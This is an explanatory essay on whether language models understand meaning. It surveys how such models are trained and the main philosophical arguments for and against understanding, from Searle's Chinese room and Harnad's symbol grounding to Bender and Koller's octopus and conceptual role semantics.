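# Understanding of meaning in language models: how to test for it, and whether it matters for capability and safety

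## What it could mean to say that a language model understands

A language model is a neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and it first learns to predict the next piece of a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. They answer questions, summarise contracts, write software and solve mathematical problems, and many people say they understand what they read. Computer scientists, linguists and philosophers disagree about whether this is true. They disagree partly about how the models work and how well they perform, but a good deal of the disagreement is about the word "understand", because AI researchers have not agreed on what it means for a machine to understand.

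### How developers make a language model

Before a language model processes text, software cuts it into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, and replaces each token with a number. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and converts to 359, 71 and 66291. The network maps each token's number to a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention mixes information from the rest of the passage into each token's vector. The vector for "bat" might start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier.

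A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a research summary from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes them as the numbers in the middle, between the words going in and the words coming out. Activations change with every input, whereas weights, the strengths of the connections between the network's units, stay fixed once training ends.

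At the end of the stack the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given all the tokens so far:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a trained model might give "be" the highest probability. To write a longer text, the software picks a token, adds it to the end and runs the network again.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, an algorithm runs the network over a huge body of text and code, often trillions of words, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The result is a base model. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) call it a completion engine because it continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers train it on high-quality example answers to sample requests, and then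 on human feedback, rewarding the kinds of response that people prefer. They also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (*International AI Safety Report 2026*), which trains the model on tasks whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and programming. Many current models are also trained on images and sound, converted into tokens.

The training recipe alone cannot settle whether a language model understands. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to argue, as people often do, that a model cannot understand anything because it only predicts the next token. The training objective explains what shaped the network, but it does not describe everything the finished network does, and post-training optimises for other things besides prediction. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, adds that pretraining produces an approximation to the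 whole distribution of language in context, not a table of canned completions. These points do not show that a model does understand, and to find out, somebody has to examine the trained model.

### Form and meaning

Form is the part of a language that anyone can observe without knowing the language: the letters or sounds, the words, and their order. A person with no English can copy the word "red", count its letters and notice that it often comes before "wine", but does not know its meaning. Meaning is surprisingly hard to state. Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, reports asking his students what "red" means. They know what it means but cannot say how they know. One usually answers that red is a colour, which gives the category and not the meaning, and another mentions wavelengths, which no child needs to know about to pick out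 red things.

It helps to divide meaning into inferential and referential meaning. Inferential meaning lies in an expression's relations to other expressions. Someone uses the inferential meaning of "manatee" when they hear that an animal is a manatee and conclude that it is a mammal. Referential meaning ties an expression to things in the world. Someone uses it when they call a horse "horse" or look in the drawer to see whether there are any spoons.

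The division follows the philosopher Diego Marconi's account of competence with a word, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Word Meaning* sets out. People usually have both kinds of competence, in different proportions, but even they can be good at reasoning with a word without being good at applying it. A zoologist who works from books may know far more facts about manatees than a layman who has lived among them, yet be worse at recognising one. Neuropsychological evidence points to a deeper separation, since some patients lose referential competence and keep inferential competence, and others show the reverse.

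Reference is only part of meaning. Kennington repeats an example from the logician Gottlob Frege, in which "the morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus but differ in meaning, and someone could know both phrases without realising that they refer to the same object. Anyone who claims that a model has learned "the meaning" of a word therefore needs to specify which part of the meaning it has learned.

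### System, target and the relation between them

In *Machine understanding*, a review by researchers in psychology, philosophy and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) offer a way to make claims about machine understanding precise. They propose that every such claim has the form "S understands T", where S is a system and T is a target.

A claim that a language model understands something should specify both the system and what it understands. "Language model" might mean the whole class of such systems, one trained model with fixed weights, that model with access to the internet, or the model and its human user together. The thing understood might be English syntax, the meanings of words, or a particular patient. Evidence about one combination does not necessarily apply to another. For example, evidence that a model with a search engine understands tax law does not by itself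 show that the model understands it without one.

Chen and colleagues sort the possible meanings of "understands" into two core accounts and two optional requirements. On a model-based account, understanding consists in what the system contains, such as a representation that mirrors the structure of the thing understood (a "world model"). On an ability-based account, it consists in what the system can do, such as predict, solve problems, and answer questions about what would have happened if things had been different. The ability-based account has a precursor in the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's view that the meaning of a word can be identified with its use. On this view, understanding "bottle" means being able to use the word appropriately in different situations.

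The representation-based and ability-based accounts of understanding each have a weakness. If a brain scan showed that someone's neurons encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the person constantly misapplied the law, few people would say that they understood it. This suggests that having the right internal representation is not enough if it doesn't guide how the person applies the law. On the ability-based account, a tester has to infer a general ability from a finite set of observations. One reason to examine a model's internals is to help close that gap.

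Either account can also include a requirement about causal history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient, Alex, through long interaction. The system has never dealt with a different person, Alex B., but she resembles Alex so closely that conversations with her would have left it in exactly the same internal state. Anyone inclined to say that the system understands Alex but not Alex B. is relying on history, because neither the system's internal state nor its abilities distinguish the two cases.

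The other optional requirement is experience. On this view, understanding some things depends on having felt something. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter "You don't know what love is" means that the daughter hasn't felt it, though the daughter may be able to define the word. This requirement is hard to test for in a machine at present, because there is no widely accepted account of subjective experience or of how to measure it.

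### A table against a formula

Chen and colleagues use two simple systems to show how much turns on the choice of account. Both take a number of seconds and output the distance an object falls in that time. LOOK-UP stores a finite table of observations: so far in one second, so far in two, and so on. EQUATION computes

d = 0.5 × g × t²

where d is the distance, t the time and g the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the Earth's surface. On a certain test LOOK-UP gives the correct answer for 83% of the inputs and EQUATION for 76%.

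EQUATION can be less accurate than LOOK-UP because its formula ignores air resistance. For a fall of three seconds, it gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 9 = 44.1 metres. If a real ball, slowed by the air, fell only 41 metres and LOOK-UP stores this measurement, then LOOK-UP is right and EQUATION is wrong. For a fall of 2.5 seconds, EQUATION gives 0.5 × 9.8 × 6.25, or about 30.6 metres, which is close to the truth, but LOOK-UP has no answer if its table covers only whole seconds.

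Which of them better understands falling objects?

| Account | What counts | Better understander |
|---|---|---|
| Ability-based, going by the test score | Accuracy on this test | LOOK-UP (83% against 76%) |
| Ability-based, going by generalisation | Success at times outside the table | EQUATION |
| Model-based | An internal representation of how distance depends on time | EQUATION |
| Either core account plus causal history | The right connection to real falling objects | Depends on where each system came from |
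| Either core account plus experience | Relevant subjective experience | No ready verdict |

As for the causal-history row, if LOOK-UP's entries are real measurements, it has a direct link to actual falling objects, including the effects of air resistance. Chen and colleagues allow that it might therefore understand a narrow target. Crediting it with understanding gravity would be too generous. Nobody has specified EQUATION's history, but its success suggests that measurements shaped it at some point.

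The two ability-based rows differ because the ranking by score depends on which times the tester happened to put in the test. The table does well if the test uses whole seconds and fails if it uses fractions. Most AI researchers who cite a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, want to know about a broader ability than answering those particular questions, and they treat the score as a sign of it.

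That is the difference between evidence for understanding and what constitutes understanding. A thermometer reading is evidence of a fever, but the fever itself is a raised body temperature, and holding the thermometer against a lamp can produce the same reading without a fever. Chen and colleagues illustrate the two positions with two imaginary scientists. Dr Benchmark holds that the test score is at least part of what understanding is, and so prefers LOOK-UP. Dr Decode holds that the score is only indirect evidence about the inside of the system, and prefers EQUATION. They agree on every fact about both systems, so no further test score would resolve their disagreement.

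The distinction matters when models take tests designed for people. A high score on the bar exam is good evidence that a law student understands the law, because students who score well tend to have wider knowledge and experience. GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023, scored in the top tenth. Its score is evidence of legal understanding only if high scores also go along with understanding in a system that learned so differently, and the score alone is not enough to establish this.

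### Block's conversation machine

*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, uses a thought experiment to argue that a system could talk sensibly about anything without being intelligent, in the sense of having thought or reason at all. The imagined system is LOOK-UP on an enormous scale, able to hold a conversation rather than just answer a physics quiz. The argument also applies to understanding.

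A person can type only so much in an hour, so the number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite, though vast. Block imagines a large team of programmers listing every one in which one party's contributions are all sensible. To keep the replies consistent, they might write them as Block's Aunt Bertha would have answered. A machine stores the list. When a judge types a sentence A, the machine finds all the conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its next sentence, B. The judge types C, and the machine searches for conversations that begin A, B, C. It can continue for the full hour, whatever the judge types, without ever giving a foolish answer. Yet Block writes that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", since all the wit in its replies comes from the programmers.

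He supports the verdict with the example of a chess player, Jones, who plays brilliantly against two grandmasters at once. Then somebody notices that Jones is copying each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board. This discovery rightly changes our opinion of him, although his moves are as good as before.

Block argues that his machine needs only to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a single conceivable counterexample refutes such a claim. This is his answer to the objection that nobody could build the machine. He supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than the number of particles in the universe.

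Others have worried that judging a system by its inner processes is a prejudice in favour of brains like ours, but Block denies this. He says it would be crude chauvinism to call Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals unintelligent just because their minds processed information quite differently. His argument rules out only one sort of inner process. He gives no positive account of what intelligence requires, saying only that his machine lacks a certain "richness" of processing, which he admits he cannot say much about. A published reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes.

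Block's argument bears on what constitutes understanding, but it does much less to weaken conversation as evidence of understanding. The lookup table he imagines would not fit in the universe, so a system that talks sensibly for an hour on any subject must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations. This is true of language models. Millière and Buckner note that the models memorise some passages word for word, but that they can memorise only a limited amount and also produce text found nowhere in their training data.

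A more realistic worry comes from a variant that Block mentions in passing, a hybrid that stores a modest number of conversations and uses a bag of tricks for everything else. Present-day sceptics make a similar claim about language models. They grant that the models go beyond memorised text, but argue that the models succeed mainly on cases similar to their training examples and become unreliable on less similar ones.

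### Performance and competence

To assess that worry, researchers borrow a distinction from cognitive science between performance, which is what a system does on a particular occasion or test, and competence, which is the underlying capacity that the test is supposed to measure. A system can have the capacity and still fail the test, or pass the test without having the capacity.

A system can perform well on a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, a model that always matched the verb to the nearest noun would correctly complete "The keys" with "are", and would look as if it had learned subject-verb agreement. But it would wrongly complete "The keys to the cabinet" with "is", because the nearest noun is now "cabinet". Matching the nearest noun is a shortcut, a surface regularity that gives right answers without that ability. A model can also give right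 answers because the test questions were in its training data, which is a constant risk with models trained on much of the internet.

A model's failures can also mislead. A model that miscounts the letters in "unhappiness" has received the word as three numbers, where a human reader sees eleven letters. The mistake may come from the format of the input, in which case it is little evidence about whether the model has learned what the word means. To guard against both kinds of error, Millière and Buckner recommend experiments with new material and careful controls, as well as studying the mechanisms inside the model that produce its answers.

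The distinction between performance and competence is different from the distinction between evidence of understanding and what understanding consists of. Someone with an ability-based account can hold that understanding is a competence and still regard any single test score as weak evidence of it.

### Human-like and functional understanding

Lin distinguishes two kinds of understanding. Functional understanding is the ability to use language and concepts correctly across a wide range of situations, whatever produces that ability. Human-like understanding resembles a person's not only in its results but also in the concepts or mechanisms involved, the history behind them or the experience that goes with them. Lin objects that people often conflate the two by taking a model's competence as proof of a human-like mind, or the absence of such a mind as proof that the competence is fake.

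Studies of models' internals give some reason to distinguish understanding from humanlike understanding. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that models develop internal structures that serve some of the same functions as human understanding, particularly seeing connections. It also finds that these structures operate in an alien way, as a "motley mix of mechanisms" without the human preference for simple explanations.

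The kind of understanding worth asking about depends partly on what a system is for. Chen and colleagues suggest that performance may matter most in a tool, while causal history and experience plausibly count for more in a therapist or companion. Some people hold that only results matter, whatever the system is for.

Functional understanding is still a demanding standard. LOOK-UP does not meet it for falling objects, despite its 83% score, because it fails on cases that fall between its entries. Block's Martians meet it fully, though their minds are unlike ours. His conversation machine is an awkward case, because by this definition it would have functional understanding of everyday talk for as long as its stored strings lasted. Anyone who finds that absurd already believes that understanding requires more than producing the right words, and needs to explain what else it requires.

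## Arguments that text alone cannot give a model meaning

Several philosophers and linguists argue that understanding requires more than the right words, and that no amount of text can supply the rest. Some say what is missing is a connection between words and the world, and others say it is an intention to say something. The oldest of these arguments applies to every computer program, whatever its input, while others apply only to systems that learn only from text.

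### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), set out to refute the claim that a program which answers questions about a story literally understands the story. He imagines doing the computer's job himself. He sits locked in a room and knows no Chinese. People give him batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching the symbols in one batch to those in another. By following the rules he hands out strings of symbols that are, unknown to him, sensible answers in Chinese. The argument runs:

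1. Searle does everything that a computer does when it runs the program.
2. He does not come to understand Chinese by doing it.
3. So running the program is not enough for understanding Chinese.

Block's argument doesn't apply to a machine with richer processing than a lookup table, but Searle's applies however rich the rules are, since he would still follow them without knowing what the symbols mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* summarizes his point as the claim that computers have syntax (the rules for handling symbols) but not semantics (what the symbols mean).

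The best-known objection, called the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the machine, like a computer's processor, which nobody thought understood Chinese by itself. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system of person, rule book and symbols. Searle answers, as *Does AlphaGo actually play Go?* (2019) recounts, that he could memorize the rule book. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still only be matching shapes.

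This answer assumes that Searle would understand whatever a system inside him understood, which defenders of the systems reply need not accept. Searle would say no if asked in English whether he understood Chinese, but the same question in Chinese might get a fluent yes. His English answer settles the matter only for people who already believe that he contains no separate system that could understand Chinese.

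Searle extends his argument to neural networks, which include language models. He imagines a "Chinese gym" full of people who pass symbols to one another by rule. None of them understands Chinese, he argues, and neither does the gym as a whole. But the second claim is the one in dispute, and it does not follow from the first, since no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese, yet the speaker does. *Symbol grounding in computational systems* (2025) draws a more modest conclusion, that Searle's opponents must explain how a system can understand Chinese when the part that handles the symbols does not. That puts the burden of proof on them but does not show that they cannot meet it.

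According to the robot reply, the room lacks only a connection to the world, which cameras and microphones could provide. Searle responds that their signals would reach him as "just more Chinese". If a dog walked past the camera, he might receive a string of symbols without knowing that a dog had caused it. Here too he looks for understanding in the operator, so the robot reply is stronger when combined with the systems reply. The whole robot, which can find the dog and follow it, might then be what understands "dog".

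If Searle's answer to the robot reply is right, training a language model on images makes no difference to whether it understands meaning, because developers convert the images into tokens and his argument isn't specific to text. According to the encyclopedia, the argument's broader conclusion is that minds must result from biological processes, which computers can at best simulate.

### The symbol grounding problem

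Grounding is whatever connects a system's symbols or internal states to the things they are about. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Stevan Harnad (1990) asked what could ground a machine's symbols so that their meaning would belong to the machine itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". The words in a book, for example, have meaning only because readers give it to them.

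Harnad asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary alone. Each symbol the learner looks up is defined by other unfamiliar symbols, which are defined by still more. Harnad thinks an adult might just manage it, because people who decipher ancient languages do something similar, drawing on a first language and on experience of the world. He thinks that nobody could learn a first language this way, and that a machine with nothing but symbols is in this position. If its symbols can get their meaning only from other symbols, none of them will ever have meaning.

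Unlike Searle, Harnad sketched a solution. Although horses cast many different shapes on the retina, a learner can pick out the features that reliably separate them from mules and donkeys, then attach the name "horse" to whatever has those features. Other words can be learned from descriptions, so someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn "zebra" from "a horse with stripes". *How Is Meaning Grounded in Dictionary Definitions?* (2008) extends this idea by looking for a minimal set of words from which a reader could learn the rest of a dictionary through definitions alone. Only those words would need a connection to something outside language.

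Harnad's original argument does not cover language models. He defined a symbol system as one that combines arbitrary tokens by explicit rules based only on the tokens' shape. He held that neural networks do not fit this definition, and he proposed them as the mechanism for learning what horses have in common. Mollo and Millière point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) that Searle's criticism targets neural networks and Harnad's does not. But a network that receives only text lacks the sensory input on which Harnad's solution depends, so the question of what connects symbols to the world also arises for the network's vectors.

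The best reply to the dictionary comparison is that a dictionary has only a line or two about each word, whereas a training set has trillions of words of ordinary text recording how people compare, count, sort and use things. The many relations between words in that text might narrow down what the words refer to, or might make up a large part of their meaning, as some theories of meaning hold. The decoding task therefore looks less hopeless, but the text still does not give the model the first language and experience that Harnad's decipherers rely on.

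### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, brought the argument to language models ("NLU" stands for natural language understanding). They define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents, which are what speakers want to get across:

M ⊆ E × I

E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and M contains every pair (e, i) in which expression e can evoke intent i. To understand e is to recover i from it. "Open the window!" goes with a wish about an actual window, which is not a piece of language. Bender and Koller define a second relation, C, between expressions and their conventional meanings, the part that stays the same whenever people use them. This too connects language to something outside it. They argue that a system trained only on form can learn neither relation:

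1. Meaning connects expressions to something that is not language.
2. Training on form shows the system only the expressions.
3. Expressions alone do not carry enough information to reveal what they are connected to.
4. So a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange telegraph messages through an underwater cable. O, a highly intelligent octopus, taps the cable. O knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and learns to predict B's replies. One day O cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. O handles small talk well. When A describes a coconut catapult she has invented, O does not know what "coconut" or "rope" refers to, but it replies "Cool idea, great job!" because B used to answer similar messages that way. Then a bear chases A. She has only a few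 sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them, but O cannot help.

In a second example, Bender and Koller imagine a model trained on all the code in the programming language Java on GitHub, a website where programmers share their work. The model has never seen what any program does when it runs. They say that asking it to run a program would be unfair because the training data lack the information needed for the test, and that this is their point.

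Colleagues objected that code on GitHub includes unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner could get Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. This condition is doubtful. If a file defines a function that doubles a number and then states that double(4) should equal 8, a model can get better at predicting the "8" by learning what the function does, without special help. Unit tests give less support to the idea that a model could learn the meaning of "coconut" from text. Java's meaning lies in the relation between programs and their outputs, and text can contain both, but it can't contain the object that "coconut" refers to.

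The strongest reply to the octopus argument is that its conclusion depends largely on how it defines meaning. People write down facts about how words relate to one another, such as that a coconut is a fruit or that rope can hold sticks together. Someone who counts these inferential relations as part of meaning can accept everything in the octopus example and conclude only that the octopus lacks referential meaning. Bender and Koller answer that such a definition ignores a core function of language, conveying intents, though they allow that models learn "some reflection of meaning". The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), adds that reference may not need personal contact, since people refer to the Andromeda galaxy without any.

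Bender and Koller also appeal to how children learn. Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Babies who heard Mandarin from a live speaker learned to tell its sounds apart, but those who heard it on television did not. These findings suggest that children need interaction. They are weak evidence about whether text is enough for a different kind of learner, especially as television provides pictures as well as words.

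Bender and Koller use the octopus story to make a claim about meaning and to predict that a system trained only on form would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. The story cannot support the prediction, because they decided that the octopus would fail. They did try the bear emergency on GPT-2, an early language model, which produced "You're not going to get away with this!" Models now give sensible advice in such cases, but that does not refute the claim about meaning. Bender and Koller had considered a similar challenge, in which models trained on separate texts in two languages learn to translate as well as models trained on matched examples. They suggest that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. If someone always chooses the second interpretation, no performance could count as evidence against their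 claim.

Their argument also covers fewer systems than people often suppose. They define a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and exempt systems whose training data specify how pieces of text relate in meaning. Post-training is enough to put most current chatbots outside that definition. Van Duijn and colleagues note that a model which runs code, or deletes a file and then cannot open it, gets feedback from the world on its use of words such as "delete". They add that this feedback is mostly text, and changes the model's weights only if developers use it for more training.

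### The "stochastic parrot"

Bender's view of meaning became famous through the phrase "stochastic parrot" ("stochastic" means involving chance), from *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which she wrote with Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and one other co-author. The paper was mainly about the risks of building ever larger language models, which Bender (2025) lists in her lecture slides as environmental and financial costs, poorly documented training data and text that misleads people. It describes a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms", guided by probabilities and "without any reference to meaning" (quoted in hidde.blog's *artificial nor intelligent*). Readers find the result coherent because they bring their own command of language to it, as A does with the octopus's messages.

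The phrase therefore combines a claim about what happens inside models with a claim about meaning. The internal structures described in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* are evidence against the first claim, that models stitch text together haphazardly. The claim about meaning needs support from the octopus argument or a similar one.

People have since used the phrase "stochastic parrot" for AI in general. The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026) objects that the phrase described bare next-token predictors, when further training was just beginning, and that today's models are nothing like them. Bender still applied it to chatbots in a 2024 lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*. Mitchell wrote an essay in March 2026 titled *No, AI is not a stochastic parrot*. According to *Hunting undead stochastic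 parrots*, a critical post on LessWrong, she distinguishes language models from "AI systems", which do not count as stochastic parrots, and defends the phrase as a guard against treating AI as human. The critic shares that concern but thinks the phrase originally served a different argument.

### Circumventing the problem

In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that models can give many correct answers without any grounding of their own because the people who wrote the training text had already done the grounding. For example, people saw snow and wrote that it is white, and a model trained on many such sentences can reproduce the pattern without any contact with snow. Floridi and colleagues say that models therefore circumvent the symbol grounding problem instead of solving it, which they call "epistemic parasitism".

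They express the idea in the mathematics of sets and relations. A person in situation h, with certain knowledge and a certain question, could consult reliable texts and arrive at a set of propositions, P_human(h). The person could also prompt a model and interpret its output, which gives another set, P_AI(h). The model is sound in that situation if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Everything the person takes from the model must also be available from the reliable texts. Air Canada's chatbot failed this condition when it described a refund policy for bereaved travellers that was not in the airline's documents.

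In the diagram by Floridi and colleagues, an arrow for experience runs from people to the world, but the model's route has no such arrow. The user turns the model's output into a proposition. The framework shows how an ungrounded system could still be reliable, but it cannot establish that models are ungrounded, because Floridi and colleagues assumed this when they drew the diagram. Someone who thought that a model interpreted its own outputs would draw it differently.

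Proponents of this view also hold that a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France", not that Paris is the capital. One objection is that many people know Paris only from reading and conversation. The dictionary research suggests that these people can learn "Paris" by description because they have already grounded words such as "city" in other ways. A model trained only on text has no grounded words to start from.

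Floridi and colleagues allow that a system with cameras or a robot body might achieve partial grounding, but object that it would still be processing digital representations of sensor data. This objection is close to Searle's "just more Chinese" reply. To defend it, they would have to explain why a digital signal from a camera grounds meaning less well than an electrical signal from an eye.

### The argument from speaker's intention

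In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) base their argument on speakers rather than on how words connect to the world. They argue that words mean something on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intention, and that language models' outputs are meaningless because the models have no such intentions.

Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita has said something false. If so, her word "bat" meant the animal, even though her listeners naturally took it to mean the equipment. They conclude that her intention helped determine the word's meaning. They extend the point to words with only one sense. Any string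 of letters could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people learn from chatbots, but they think readers supply the meaning, which they call "ersatz" meaning. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell out Sita's sentence, a passer-by would read it as English while knowing that the ant had said nothing. Similarly, when someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it outputs that a bat is a mammal and can fly, the reader takes "bat" to mean the animal because only that reading answers the question and is true. The reader gains a true belief by treating the text as if a competent speaker had written it.

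Sita's case is good evidence that an intention can decide between two meanings, but it does not show that words without an intention behind them have no meaning. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a photocopy of Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because the copier preserves what Carson meant. So a machine can produce meaningful words without intending anything, as long as their meaning comes from someone who intended it. A model's outputs also derive from what people meant, though much less directly.

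They answer that a model responds only to the statistics of its training text. They imagine English\*, a language with the same syntax as English but very different meanings. If text in English\* had the same statistics as text in English, a model trained on it would end up with the same weights and give the same outputs as a model trained on English. People probably could not talk about quite different things in exactly the same patterns over trillions of words. Even if they could, anyone who thinks that causal history matters can say that the two models' words differ in meaning because the words came from different communities. Chen and colleagues' AI therapist might understand Alex but not Alex B for the same kind of reason.

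The premise that models lack intentions is weaker. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit intention is a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, and it doesn't require conscious planning. For example, Sita intends the animal if her concept of the animal leads her to say "bat". They deny that a model can have anything similar, partly because it encodes "bat" as the same vector whichever sense is involved. But only the initial vector is the same. Attention then changes it to fit the context, such as when "baseball" comes earlier. The activations that lead a model to output "bat" after a question about flying mammals can therefore differ from those that produce the word in a cricket report. Researchers have to look inside the model to find out whether such activations represent animals or only which words tend to occur together.

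Two of their other reasons are no stronger. They infer from the training objective that any implicit beliefs a model has must be about correlations between tokens, which is the redescription fallacy. They also point out that the same kind of network can process amino acids or brain scans, so nothing in its vectors marks them as language, but nothing in nerve impulses marks them as language either. A better reason is that models choose tokens partly at random and can contradict themselves when asked the same question again, unlike someone expressing a settled belief. But this inconsistency is a matter of degree, and developers may be able to reduce it.

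### What better models could change

Some of these arguments would apply to a model that never made a mistake, and some would lose their force if developers gave the model more than text.

| Argument | Would flawless performance answer it? | Would cameras or a robot body answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searle's Chinese room | No | No, if "just more Chinese" is a good answer |
| Harnad's grounding problem | No | Yes, if the system learned to connect names with what it sensed |
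| Bender and Koller's claim that form cannot teach meaning | No | Yes, as far as the new data reveal what speakers intend |
| Bender and Koller's prediction of failure on a sensitive test | Yes | Not needed |
| Floridi and colleagues' circumvention argument | No | Partly |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument from intention | No | Only if it gave the model suitable intentions |

Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe intentions as depending on how a model's internal states lead to its outputs, so discoveries about existing models could undermine their argument even if training doesn't change. Such discoveries could also undermine the claim that models stitch words together haphazardly. Searle's argument is the least vulnerable to new evidence, because he grants from the start that the room's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. For the same reason, his argument gives no reason to expect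 a language model to fail at any particular task.

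## Ways a model trained on text could acquire meaning

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed four ways a language model could acquire meaning without cameras or a body. On one account, meaning comes from the relations among a model's concepts. The other three accounts concern reference, which they attribute respectively to an internal structure that mirrors the world, a causal link to the people who wrote the training text, and training that rewards accurate answers. These accounts are compatible, since a word could get its inferential meaning from one source and its reference from another.

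### Conceptual roles

According to conceptual role semantics, a concept gets its meaning from its place in a network of inferences. Someone who hears that Ann bought a car and concludes that she bought a vehicle is using part of the role of "car". People use their concepts in this way when they write, so a model might learn these roles from text and thereby acquire inferential meaning.

Piantadosi and Hill defended this view of language models in 2022. They point out, as Millière and Buckner report, that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful although neither has a clear referent. Nobody has seen a perpetual motion machine, but people know that it would run forever without fuel and that physics rules it out. A model can learn these facts from text.

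The main objection is that statistical relations are not inferences. "Salt" and "pepper" often occur together, but neither follows from the other. Inferences can also be right or wrong. Someone who accepts that Ann bought a car but denies that she bought a vehicle has made a mistake, while a string of words can be improbable without being mistaken. Millière and Buckner think it unclear whether next-token prediction produces real conceptual roles or only an imitation of them. They add that Ned Block, who developed conceptual role semantics, required the network of concepts to connect sensory input with behaviour. A model trained only on text has no obvious equivalent of either.

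The view also has a problem even for human language. If every inference involving "car" contributes to the word's meaning, then learning one new fact about cars changes that meaning, and perhaps the meanings of all the related words too. This makes it hard to explain how two people ever mean the same thing by a word.

Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, argues that models must have learned more than which words occur together, because their weights can store only a small fraction of their training text. He gives the example of filling the gap in "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou ____". People who remember the Shakespeare sonnet write "viewest", and everyone else has to guess, as a model usually does. Søgaard thinks that guessing well requires a world model, by which he means a broad network of concepts linked by recognisable relations, such as "is a kind of".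 He requires the network to be broad so that a water clock does not count as understanding time.

The premise about memory is well supported, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. A shortage of memory forces a model to compress its training text, and shortcuts are a form of compression. A program that only counted three-word sequences would store very little of the text but could still guess the next word better than chance. The argument shows that models do something besides memorise, but to find out whether they draw inferences, researchers have to test them on cases where word statistics and valid inference lead to different answers.

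### Structural similarity

The distances among a model's word vectors might mirror the relations among the things the words name. If the match were close enough, there would be only one good way to pair the words with the things, and this pairing could give the words referential meaning.

Søgaard's main evidence is that researchers have extracted bilingual dictionaries without using any translation examples. They train one set of word vectors on English text and another on text in a second language that is not a translation of the English. They then look for a transformation that aligns the two sets. Early methods needed a few known word pairs to start from, such as the numbers from 1 to 50. Later methods instead used two competing networks, one trained to transform the English vectors and the other to distinguish the transformed vectors from real second-language vectors. Training continues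 until the second network can no longer distinguish them. Each English word's likely translation is then the second-language word whose vector is nearest to the transformed English vector.

An invented example shows why this can work. Suppose that in vectors trained on English, "dog" and "wolf" are 2 apart, "dog" and "boat" are 4 apart, and "wolf" and "boat" are 5 apart. In vectors trained on Finnish, "koira" and "susi" are 2 apart, "koira" and "vene" are 4 apart, and "susi" and "vene" are 5 apart. The only pairing that preserves all three distances matches "koira" with "dog", "susi" with "wolf" and "vene" with "boat".

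Søgaard argues as follows:

1. If models had learned only syntax or inferential meaning, nobody could extract dictionaries in this way.
2. Researchers can extract them.
3. So models have learned more than syntax and inferential meaning.

The first premise is doubtful. A person who knew neither English nor Finnish could match the six words by their distances and still not know that "koira" has anything to do with dogs. Both sets of vectors come from text, so the match needs only similar relations among words in the two languages. These relations are probably similar because English and Finnish speakers write about the same world, but this does not show that the vectors refer to that world.

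Matches between text and other kinds of data are better evidence. Søgaard cites work that aligned the vectors of language models with those of image models using very little supervision, which connects the word "dog" to pictures of dogs. He calls the result weak referential semantics because it ties words to another representation of the world rather than to the world itself. He adds that people don't generally have direct access to the world either.

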